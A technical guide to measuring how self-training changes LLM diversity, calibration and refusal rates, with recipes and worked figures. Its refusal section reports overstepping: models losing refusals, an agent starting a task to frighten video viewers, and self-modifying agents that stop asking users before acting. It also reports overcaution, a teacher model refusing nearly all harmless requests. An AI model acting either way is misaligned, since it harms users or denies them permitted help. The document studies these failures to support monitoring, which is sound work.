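Ordinary problems have no labelled chains, so the reward has to depend on a judgement of how similar the solutions are. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave correct solutions a higher reward if they used an uncommon high-level strategy. Across maths, physics and medical problems, pass@k rose and pass@1 did not fall. *ExTra* (2026) rewarded novelty only in correct answers. On six maths benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's pass@1 by 4.0 points and its pass@16 by 4.2 points compared with ordinary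 GRPO. In these experiments, rewarding diversity improved coverage without reducing accuracy.

Requiring correctness when rewarding novelty probably matters, because nonsense can also be novel. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) rewarded models in a long conversation for differing in meaning from everything said earlier. Measured diversity rose, but the reward was not enough to sustain it without the text degenerating. The conversation had no answer key, so the result is weak evidence about self-training on maths but more relevant to self-training on open-ended tasks.

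Pass@k can also rise without the model learning more strategies. If a model that keeps using only one method raises its solve rate on a problem from 10% to 20%, its pass@4 rises from 34% to 59%. *SPS* (2026) makes the same point and also compares the similarity of whole solutions.

### A measurement recipe

The recipe below measures coverage, strategy and wording separately. The trained model and the frozen control should go through all of it.

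1. **Fix the sampler.** Use one temperature and one top-p for every model and every round, with no repetition penalty and a different seed for each request. A temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded shows the model's own distribution, and a second set at the settings users will get shows what they will see. Choosing the best temperature for each model separately could hide the loss.

2. **Draw enough answers.** For problems with an answer key, 64 answers each is a reasonable start. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

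   pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

   where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 4 correct answers out of 64, pass@16 is 69%. Drawing only 16 answers would give either 0% or 100% for that problem, which is much noisier.

3. **Plot the curve.** Average the estimates over problems for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. If the trained model's curve starts above the control's and ends below it, the model has gained accuracy and lost coverage. Short-answer problems are better for this than multiple-choice ones, where guessing lifts the right-hand end.

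4. **Group the correct answers by strategy.** A judge model can decide whether two solutions use the same method, without knowing which model wrote them. Some test pairs should be paraphrases of one solution, to check that the judge ignores wording. Wrong answers go in a separate analysis, because they vary in many ways, and a model that makes fewer mistakes would otherwise look less diverse.

5. **Compute the effective number.** For each problem, find the share of pairs of different answers that use the same strategy. Average this share over the problems that both models solved at least twice, then divide one by the result. Using pairs avoids a bias in the squared shares, which make small samples look less diverse than they are. Report the plain count of strategies beside it, using the same number of correct answers from each model.

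6. **Check wording on open-ended prompts.** A hundred prompts with 16 answers each will do for a first look. Cut the pooled text from each model to the same number of words before counting different words, repeated phrases and shared openings. Have a judge rate coherence too, so that decaying text does not count as variety.

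## Calibration

A model that settles on fewer answers also gives those answers higher probabilities, so self-training that reduces diversity can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a pharmacist double-checks only the answers that a model marks as uncertain. If the model becomes more confident in all its answers, the pharmacist will catch fewer mistakes, even though the model makes no more of them than before.

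### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n/N) · |accuracy − confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin and N is the total.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 60 of them, and 48 of those are right. It has a confidence of 0.6 in the other 40, and 24 of those are right. Accuracy is 0.8 in the first bin, 0.1 below the confidence, and 0.6 in the second, equal to the confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. After some rounds of training, the model still gets 72 answers right, but its confidence is now 0.9 in all 100, so the ECE rises to 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18.

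ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, is positive when a model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. It rose from +0.06 before training to +0.18 after.

A low ECE can also be uninformative. If the model had a confidence of 0.72 in every answer, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help the pharmacist choose which answers to check. Confidence helps with that choice only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. This is called discrimination, and the standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example, the 72 right and 28 wrong answers make 2,016 pairs. Before training, the right answer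 has the higher confidence in 768 pairs and ties in 960, so AUROC is 0.62. After training, every pair ties, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) shows why both ECE and AUROC are necessary. Training a 7-billion-parameter agent with calibration rewards cut its mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, when only 5.7% of its steps succeeded. Much of the fall in ECE came from this general drop in confidence toward the agent's low success rate. AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, which is the evidence that the agent also became better at telling better attempts from worse ones.

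### What a temperature can correct

The temperature that controls sampling can also rescale a model's confidence after training. If the model gives option i a probability pᵢ, the rescaled probability is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T)

A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. With options at 90%, 5%, 3% and 2%, a T of 2 reduces the first to 64%. The same option remains the most probable, so accuracy does not change. To find T, the developer takes questions with known answers and picks the value that makes those answers most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that adjusting this single number was often the most effective correction available.

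In the example, a temperature could lower all 100 confidences from 0.9 to 0.72, which would bring the ECE to zero. But AUROC would stay at 0.5, because right and wrong answers would still have the same confidence. With more than two options, rescaling can change how some answers rank by confidence, but the adjustment doesn't depend on which answers are correct. Rescaling can therefore easily correct a shift in overall confidence, but restoring lost discrimination usually requires changing the training.

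### Five rounds on a small model

Sumit and colleagues measured the two properties separately in a self-training loop on Qwen3-1.7B. In each round, the model gave short answers to the same 3,000 trivia and search questions, and they trained it for two passes on all of its answers, right or wrong. Each round continued training the previous round's model. They ran the loop with three seeds.

They tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the self-training loop. For each question, they prompted the model for the answer and read the log-probability of each option letter. They then subtracted that letter's average over all the questions to remove any general preference for, say, "A".

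After five rounds, accuracy had fallen only from 0.573 to 0.567, and AUROC only from 0.711 to 0.704. The confidence gap, measured from a calibrated start, had risen to +0.049. Accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers had also fallen, from 0.867 to 0.800, or from 104 right answers out of 120 to an average of 96. AUROC hardly reflects this drop because it gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, including pairs in which the model is unsure of both.

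Raw ECE rose by only 0.015, because the round-zero model was already extremely overconfident. Its mean confidence was 0.963 at an accuracy of 0.573, so its ECE was 0.391 and its confidence could rise by at most 0.037. Raw ECE would also improve under any training that made this model less confident, even if it made the model badly underconfident.

Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated first. They fitted a temperature to the round-zero model on half the questions, applied the same temperature to the final model, and measured the confidence gap on the other half. Then they swapped the halves and averaged the results. The fitted temperature was about 10.5, which is high enough to reveal changes that are too small to see in raw confidence. If a model's odds on one of two options rise from a million to one to ten billion to one, its raw confidence changes by one part in a million. At a temperature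 of 10.5, the same change in odds raises its confidence from 79% to 90%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also argues for comparing models after temperature scaling, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

The rise of 0.049 had little effect on ECE even after this correction. The final model's ECE was 0.090 with the round-zero temperature, and would have been 0.089 with a new temperature fitted on labels. Part of any ECE is noise, because accuracy in a bin of 30 answers will miss the true rate by several points, and ECE adds up the sizes of these misses, so those in opposite directions don't cancel. With 300 answers spread evenly over ten bins and an accuracy near 57%, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.07. The signed gap doesn't have this bias, so it is a better measure of small drift.

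### Why the model became more confident

Training for a single pass on exact samples from the model should not consistently change its confidence. This loop instead trained on every answer twice and sampled at a top-p of 0.95. Sumit and colleagues tested the effect of each difference by measuring how much of the model's token entropy remained after a round.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round |
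|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 79.5% |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 85.6% |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 88.1% |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 94.4% |
| One pass, exact sampling | 100.3% |

In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Removing the second pass reduced this drop more than removing top-p did, so the researchers attribute most of the sharpening to repetition. The control in the third row took as many training steps as the single-pass run but still fitted each answer twice. It achieved a little over half of the single-pass run's improvement, so training less accounted for much of the benefit. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, but this run and the one that only removed top-p had just one seed each.

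The effect of truncation also compounds over rounds. The most likely token had a probability of at least 95% at 73% of steps in the round-zero model and at 90% of steps after five rounds. At those steps, the sampler could select only that token, so each sharper model produced even less varied training data.

However, the model became miscalibrated even though its entropy stayed flat. The version with one pass and exact sampling ended with a confidence gap of −0.073 on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that fitting tokens the model already expects makes it more confident, while fitting tokens it finds surprising makes it less confident, so removing only the first effect lowers its confidence overall.

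### Remedies that overshoot

Sumit and colleagues also tried changing the loss and the data. Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. An entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probabilities. Focal loss keeps every token but gives less weight to those the model predicts confidently. Reference mixing replaces half of the model's answers with answers from the dataset. The table shows results after five rounds, averaged over three seeds. The confidence gaps use the round-zero temperature, and the last column uses no temperature correction.

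| Version of the loop | Confidence gap | AUROC | Accuracy of surest fifth | Change in raw ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 | +0.015 |
| One pass | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 | −0.001 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 | +0.005 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 | +0.014 |
| Two exact samples per question | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 | −0.010 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 | −0.034 |
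| Half reference answers | −0.190 | 0.720 | 0.881 | −0.072 |

Accuracy was between 0.563 and 0.569 in every row. A developer who relied on raw ECE would choose reference mixing, even though it left the model furthest from calibrated. A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus kept the confidence gap small but did not clearly improve AUROC. Focal loss and two samples per question improved AUROC but made the model underconfident.

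These differences are small, and the researchers did not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons. They also couldn't separate the effect of focal loss from that of training less. In a single-seed test, keeping only the half of the answers the model was most confident in gave a gap of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. That points to a risk in loops that select by confidence. None of the versions selected answers by correctness, so the results don't show how these remedies behave in a loop that is raising accuracy.

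### Recalibrating without labels

Since a temperature can undo an overshoot, the remaining difficulty is finding the right one each round. Fitting it the usual way takes questions with known answers. Sumit and colleagues used a method they call entropy matching, which needs labels only once:

1. Fit a temperature to the round-zero model on labelled questions.
2. At that temperature, compute the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options for each question, and average it. This average is the reference value.
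3. After each round, run the new model on the same questions. The answers are no longer needed.
4. Raise or lower the temperature until the new model's average entropy equals the reference value. Average entropy rises with temperature, so a simple search finds the match.
5. Use that temperature for the new model's confidences until the next round.

On a question with two options, the round-zero model might give probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 10, an entropy of 0.72 bits. After one round of self-training, the same temperature might give 90% and 10%, or 0.47 bits. Raising the temperature to about 15.8 would then restore the original probabilities.

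For the focal-loss model, entropy matching reduced ECE from 0.147 to 0.094, compared with 0.091 for a temperature fitted on labels. The model kept its advantage in AUROC, at 0.750 compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same treatment. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained only on reference answers, ECE fell from 0.247 to 0.057. Entropy matching did worst after label smoothing, a loss that trains the model toward less extreme probabilities. ECE there was 0.102, compared with 0.081 for a temperature fitted on labels.

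Entropy matching works only if accuracy stays about the same, as it did in these experiments. If a loop raises accuracy from 57% to 75%, holding entropy at its old level will tend to hold confidence near 57%, leaving the improved model underconfident. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in matching a fine-tuned model's confidence to that of the model it came from. Where the two models chose different answers, the earlier model's confidence applied to its own answer, which was more often wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the temperature only on questions where the two models agreed. For a 12-billion-parameter model on the general-knowledge test MMLU, this cut average ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly better than the 9.8% from fitting on labels. A developer whose target is improving should still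 check the temperature against labels from time to time.

### Evidence from self-revision

An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), also reported growing overconfidence under self-improvement, though most of the study concerns revision without training. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answered MMLU questions, then criticised and revised their answers over several rounds. ECE generally rose, and high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first.

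Huang and colleagues also included fine-tuned models, but they trained them on an existing dataset of corrections, and the rounds that followed were again revisions, not further training. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about training loops. Fine-tuning improved the weaker model's ECE and worsened the stronger model's.

The paper also contradicts itself on when to recalibrate. According to the abstract, calibrating after every round reduces ECE most, but according to the introduction, results and conclusion, calibrating once after all the revisions does. In the results, this schedule gave a markedly lower ECE than the other two, and for the weaker model, calibrating first or after every round was worse than not calibrating at all.

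When to fit a temperature matters less if the temperature only changes how the developer reads the model's confidence. The final model needs its own temperature, and fitting one in earlier rounds does no harm because it doesn't change the weights. The timing matters more if the loop uses confidence to select its training data.

### Rewards for agreement and confidence

In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of publicly released models trained without labels on 14,000 maths problems. The rewards were agreement with the majority, self-certainty (how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform) and low entropy. Confidence here is the average probability of the tokens in a response. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B-Base.

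| Reward | MATH-500: accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AIME 2024: accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6% | 0.911 | 0.305 | 13.8% | 0.911 | 0.773 |
| Majority vote | 78.2% | 0.962 | 0.180 | 12.1% | 0.943 | 0.822 |
| Self-certainty | 83.2% | 0.964 | 0.132 | 20.0% | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Low entropy | 79.0% | 0.967 | 0.177 | 14.2% | 0.960 | 0.818 |

Confidence rose in every case. On MATH-500, accuracy rose faster, so ECE improved. On the harder AIME problems, majority voting and low entropy brought no clear gain in accuracy, and ECE got worse. Testing only on problems that the loop has made easy can therefore miss overconfidence on harder ones. Changes in ECE are more informative than its absolute levels, because an average token probability of 0.95 does not mean that the final answer is 95% likely to be right.

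*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* found that performance under every reward of this kind rose and then fell, and that the timing depended mainly on how well the starting model's confidence matched its correctness. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which proposed an entropy reward, warns that overconfidence can make the method "fail catastrophically", although confidence and accuracy were usually correlated in its experiments.

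Rewards based on an answer key can cause overconfidence too. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They measured calibration error only in bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, so that rising accuracy wouldn't mask the problem, and it grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that the best policy under such a reward puts all its probability on one correct response, but the reward doesn't require this, because any mixture of correct responses earns the same reward.

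Calibration also depends on details of the algorithm. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models learned to predict the probability of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.239 on synthetic data, and leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation reduced it to 0.002. Accuracy was 0.75 in both cases.

One result seems to contradict this. van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, had a 2-billion-parameter model rank its own answers by confidence and trained it to prefer the confident ones. On easy science questions, ECE fell from 16.1% to 5.1% with reinforcement learning, though it rose to 18.8% with DPO. The model was already 97% accurate, so overconfidence could explain at most 3 points of the original error. The rest was underconfidence, so becoming more confident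 was the right correction for that model. Developers therefore need to check whether a model starts out overconfident or underconfident before deciding that a rise in confidence is harmful.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Loops can also reward calibration directly. The method from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence c with its answer and pays

reward = z − (c − z)²

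where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this improved calibration but gave lower accuracy than plain GRPO. They blame a conflict between the two goals. Right answers tend to be the confident ones, so making them more probable also raises average confidence, which is already too high. Their alternative applies one reward to the tokens of the reasoning and another to the tokens that state the confidence. Averaged over five maths tests, it matched GRPO's accuracy and cut ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

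Zhang and colleagues did something similar without labels, using the share of sampled answers that agree with the response as the target for stated confidence. If 24 of 32 samples give the same result, the target is 75%. On four AIME problems, training without further protection made the model converge on a wrong answer, which raised the agreement and therefore the target, until the stated confidence approached 100%. To counter this, they take the targets from a running average of the shares, which moves only 1% of the way toward the latest values after each pass through the data.

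Calibration learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another. After training with an answer key on maths, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.080 on competition maths but 0.730 on factual questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models kept stating the same few confidence values, such as one of two or three percentages. Training changed how often they used each value, which improved calibration on average but not the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

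### A measurement recipe

1. **Choose the questions.** Use at least 600 multiple-choice questions from outside the loop, and preferably 2,000, with some from the target's subject and some from others. At an accuracy near 57%, one reading of the confidence gap or AUROC has a standard error of about 2 points with 600 questions and 1 point with 2,000. Keep the same questions every round.

2. **Read the computed confidence.** Take the log-probability of each option letter after a fixed prompt and subtract the letter's average. Store these values without rounding. In Sumit and colleagues' round-zero model, 283 of 600 answers had a probability of at least 0.999999, and rounding would have turned many of them into ties.

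3. **Ask for a stated confidence too.** *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cautions that different confidence measures need not rank answers in the same order, and users usually see only what the model writes. Ask for a percentage with every answer, using the same wording each round, and count how many distinct values the model uses. A loop whose judge penalises expressions of doubt could change this number while the computed confidence stays put.

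4. **Calibrate the round-zero model.** Fit its temperature on half the questions, test it on the other half, then swap. Keep both temperatures for all later rounds.

5. **Recompute after each round.** Record accuracy, mean confidence, the confidence gap at the round-zero temperature, AUROC, and accuracy among the most confident fifth. For stated confidence, record the same figures without a temperature. Fit a new temperature as well, and compare ECE under the old and new ones.

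6. **Find the null for ECE.** Treat each confidence as the true chance of being right, draw right and wrong at random on that basis, and compute ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows what a perfectly calibrated model would score on a test of this size.

If the calibration gap has changed but AUROC has not, refitting the temperature will probably be enough to correct the computed confidence. If AUROC or accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers has fallen by more than the noise, the developer should examine the self-training loop, starting with repeated passes, truncated sampling and any selection by confidence.

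## Refusal of harmful and harmless requests

After repeated self-training, a model may become more or less willing to help with all requests, or it may get worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. To see which has happened, a developer needs to measure both the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless requests it refuses, known as the over-refusal rate.

### Why one rate misleads

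Suppose each request looks dangerous to a model to some degree, and the model refuses when this apparent danger passes a threshold. Harmful requests usually look more dangerous, but the two groups overlap. If apparent danger follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, these four models are possible:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
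| Round zero | 90% | 10% |
| Lower threshold | 98% | 30% |
| Higher threshold | 70% | 2% |
| Poorer discrimination | 80% | 20% |

The second model would score best on a test with only harmful requests, and the third would score best on one with only harmless requests. Yet both distinguish harmful from harmless requests exactly as well as the round-zero model does. Only the fourth model has become worse at this, though it would score better than the third on harmful requests alone.

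*SafeSteer* (2026), a study of safety training, reports an extreme case. Its teacher model, which was steered toward refusing, refused nearly all of the harmless instructions in AlpacaEval. Such a model would score almost perfectly on a test with only harmful requests.

Safety training has to balance the two rates. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the usual supervised loss as

loss = α · (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (loss on answers to harmless requests)

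where α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety but may make the model less useful. A self-training loop on maths problems amounts to setting α to zero, because its data contains no harmful requests. Nothing in the loss then rewards the model for continuing to refuse.

Many safety tests measure a "safe rate", the share of replies that a judge model classifies as harmless. This differs from the refusal rate because a garbled reply to a harmful request also counts as safe. If self-training makes a weak model more coherent, its safe rate can fall even though it refuses as often as before.

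### Self-training on coding tasks

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence of lost refusals. It compares publicly released self-trained models with the models they started from. Four of the self-trained models came from Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents coding tasks and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. The first three columns of figures show safe rates on harmful requests, and the last shows how often the model clearly declined to write malicious code.

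| Starting model | HarmBench (400 requests) | HEx-PHI (300) | SALAD-Bench (about 21,300) | RedCode-Gen (160) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

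All 14 figures fell. Over the same training, all four models improved by 7.6 to 13.5 points on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability. A developer who monitored only this target would have missed the declines.

To see how safety declined during training, Shao and colleagues trained the two 7-billion-parameter models themselves for 200 steps and measured the HarmBench safe rate every 10 steps. The smoothed curves slope downward, which they interpret as a gradual, cumulative loss of safety.

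They also tested two systems that train agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software. AgentGen started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and trained it on planning tasks in machine-generated environments. The resulting model's safe rate on 2,000 agent scenarios also fell. SEAgent operates a computer and trains on tasks that get harder as it improves. On a set of 140 risky tasks, its rate of completing unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. In one of these tasks, a user wanted to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The agent refused before self-training, but afterwards it opened an image editor and started the task.

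SEAgent's results for single scenarios are much less reliable than its overall result because each scenario had only a dozen or so cases. The unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on reCAPTCHA tasks. The multimedia rates, 60.0% before training and 91.7% after, cannot both come from the same dozen or so cases, so the two measurements probably don't cover exactly the same tasks.

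### What the design can support

Sampling noise could explain some of the smaller falls in the table. The 7-billion-parameter base model's drop on HarmBench is 18 requests out of 400, and two independent measurements of an unchanged model could differ by that much. The SALAD-Bench falls of 6 to 9 points are far too large to be noise, since that test has more than fifty times as many requests. The falls on RedCode-Gen, where one model went from declining 50 requests to declining one, are also far too large.

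Shao and colleagues report no repeated training seeds for these experiments and no repeated evaluations of an untrained copy. The four Absolute Zero models partly make up for this because they are separate training runs that all moved in the same direction, but they share one method and one family of starting models.

Those starting models limit the conclusion more than the missing seeds do. The two in the first rows are base models, which have had little training to refuse anything, and they already gave harmful replies to more than a third of the HarmBench requests. Self-training may have eroded a weak tendency to refuse that would be stronger in a finished chatbot. It may also have made the models better at producing usable answers, which lowers a safe rate without affecting refusals. That explanation fits RedCode-Gen poorly, because the judge there counted only replies that declined and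 contained no code. AgentGen is the best evidence that a model with instruction training can also come to refuse less, though it is a single model.

All these tests used harmful requests. The results therefore can't show whether the models became more permissive in general or worse at recognising harm.

### A ten-point fall that did not repeat

Xu and colleagues tested refusals in their study of three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B, and their first result seemed to confirm the loss. On ten harmful prompts, the model trained on its own correct answers refused 10 percentage points less often than before. They then wrote fifty prompts in nine categories, including fraud, violence and self-harm, sampled four replies to each, and ran the whole test three times on the same stored models.

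| Training data | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers kept | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority answers kept | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The figures are changes in the refusal rate, in percentage points. The second run for the majority-vote model had a 95% interval from −19.6 to −3.4, so on its own it would have looked like a statistically significant loss of safety. The other two runs used the same model, and neither showed a drop nearly as large.

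With fifty prompts, a change had to be about 9 to 12 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Xu and colleagues therefore concluded that any change was smaller than about eleven points, and did not claim that refusals were unchanged. All six readings are negative, which suggests a small fall, but they come from the same fifty prompts and the same two trained models.

This result is compatible with the losses in Absolute Zero, where HarmBench scores fell by 4.5 to 7.8 points. A fifty-prompt test would probably have missed every one of those drops. It would have detected a loss as large as the one on malicious code if that loss had extended to the other kinds of request.

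The scoring rule could also have missed changes in refusals, because it counted a reply as a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the first 400 characters. A model that began to deflect politely without such a phrase would have seemed to comply.

### Harmful compliance after consistency training

Africa and Mani measured harmful compliance in models with deliberately planted flaws, before and after training the models to agree with themselves. They used StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores how much real help a reply gives to a forbidden request, from 0 (none) to 1. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and scores rose in 489 of 494 runs.

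The direction of the change is highly consistent, but its size is less certain. An appendix table gives an average of 0.067 for 482 runs in which the models generated their own training answers. One appendix passage also describes the rise in scores as restored safety, while the main text and the figure caption correctly treat lower scores as safer.

The starting score of 0.003 may reflect earlier fine-tuning rather than refusals. Before consistency training, the researchers had fine-tuned the models on narrow data, in one case restaurant reviews labelled with a single digit. A model that has learned to reply with digits gives no useful help, and training on fuller answers could raise its score just by restoring normal replies. Reading a sample of the low-scoring replies would show whether they were refusals.

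### When refusals survive

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass a program's check or match an answer key. It reports, based on experiments and a theoretical analysis, that this training improved reasoning without making the model less safe.

One reason to expect little change in refusals is that the ideal policy under reinforcement learning keeps the relative probabilities of replies that earn the same reward. A maths reward is the same whether the model refuses a harmful request or complies, so if the starting model refused a request 95% of the time, the ideal trained model does too.

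Real training only approximates this. The loop never presents the harmful request, so the penalty for moving away from the starting model never acts on it directly, and some loops have no such penalty. The update that improves the maths answers also changes weights that produce refusals. A maths reward gives the model no incentive to stop refusing, but training could still damage refusals by accident.

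An experiment by Shao and colleagues gives some support to the idea that reinforcement learning lowers the safe rate less than supervised fine-tuning does. They took the correct solutions that the 7-billion-parameter coding model had produced during Absolute Zero training and used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on them. Its safe rate fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, compared with 63.5% after Absolute Zero's reinforcement learning. The comparison is preliminary because they ran each method only once. A verifiable reward does not guarantee that the safe rate will hold, since Absolute Zero uses one and the rate still fell 7 points.

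Earlier safety training seems to offer some protection. In Africa and Mani's experiments, models built on Llama-3.1-8B ended with an average StrongREJECT score of 0.103, while those built on its instruction-tuned version ended at 0.022. A developer who starts from a well-trained chatbot can reasonably expect smaller losses than those in the Absolute Zero results, though these averages don't show how much each group changed.

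There is also evidence that over-refusal can stay low when a loop trains on refusals. In *SafeSteer*, student models learned safety from the teacher that refused almost everything. Across four starting models, neither the students nor the original models over-refused on the AlpacaEval instructions. These were ordinary requests, however, and over-refusal is most likely on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

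### Why self-training might weaken refusals

Shao and colleagues found nothing unsafe in the problems and solutions that Absolute Zero had generated, so the models did not learn harmful behaviour by copying examples of it. These researchers, and others who studied fine-tuning earlier, have proposed several other causes.

One possible cause is forgetting. Training on maths or code changes weights that refusals also depend on, and no example in the loop corrects the damage. If this is the main cause, other unpractised abilities should decline too, and mixing some refusals into the training data should help. Shao and colleagues tried to repair the damage after training by using DPO on 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe replies. This raised the base model's HarmBench safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, close to the original 64.0%. But the gain was only 13 requests out of 400, and they did not report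 whether the model also began to refuse harmless ones.

Safety training may also be shallow, changing a model's surface behaviour but leaving most of what it learned in pretraining intact. A small update could then undo it, even one unrelated to safety. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes a form of safety training intended to go deeper, in which the example refusals come after a few agreeable words, so that refusing does not depend on how a reply begins. If shallowness is the cause, refusals should weaken early in training, and they should weaken less in models given this deeper safety training.

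A third possibility is that the model learns to treat each prompt as a task to complete, because every round rewards it for doing what the prompt asks and never for declining. This would weaken refusals most when harmful requests look like the training tasks, and the Absolute Zero results fit that pattern. Refusals of malicious coding requests nearly disappeared, while the rate of safe replies to general harmful requests fell by several points. The two tests score replies differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

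These causes can operate together, and no experiment so far has separated them. A developer can still use them to choose probes. The harmful probes should include coding requests in a coding loop and requests that look like word problems in a maths loop.

### Agents that change without training

Accumulated memory can make an agent refuse fewer harmful requests even when its weights don't change. Shao and colleagues found that a 480-billion-parameter coding model refused 99.4% of malicious coding requests without notes from its earlier tasks and 54.4% with them.

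*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied personal-assistant agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools while their weights stay fixed. Each agent was paired with a copy that could not make these changes, equivalent to a frozen control. The self-modifying agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests, and the copies failed none.

That zero arose because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanging copy would pass. Across all candidate tests, the changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). Even this 8-point difference is probably inflated, because the search kept revising the tests toward ones that only the changing agent would fail.

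The study is mainly useful for monitoring because it describes a failure that ordinary refusal tests miss. Das and colleagues call it guardrail erosion, in which an agent stops asking for confirmation or authorisation before it acts. The user's request may be harmless, so the agent has no reason to refuse it, but it should still check first. For example, an assistant that a user has praised for being quick might later send a message without asking. If a self-trained model will work as an agent, its probes should include tasks in which the right response is to ask before acting.

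### A measurement recipe

1. Use about 250 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes, with four replies to each. Since Xu and colleagues' fifty prompts could detect a change of about 11 points, a 5-point change needs about 240. Established benchmarks can supply most of the harmful prompts, which saves the developer from writing them.

2. Sort the harmful prompts into bands by how much damage a helpful reply could do, for example 75 mild, 75 serious and 100 severe. Drift usually appears first among the mild prompts, where the model is already undecided. In the severe band, any helpful reply deserves attention. Even if the model refuses all 100 severe prompts, the true rate of compliance on prompts like these could still be about 3%.

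3. Write the look-alikes to match the harmful prompts in topic and vocabulary. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process resembles a violent request, and a parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix resembles a request for a poison. Ordinary requests for recipes or travel advice catch only gross over-refusal. Ask a few people to confirm that each look-alike really is harmless, and drop the ones they disagree about.

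4. Label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer, a full answer, or incoherent or cut off. Without the last label, a model that has collapsed into repetition would look perfectly safe. Grade the harm in each reply as well, and report the whole distribution of grades. In the HEx-PHI results above, a reply counted as unsafe only if it scored 5 out of 5, although a score of 4 already meant that it contained explicitly prohibited content.

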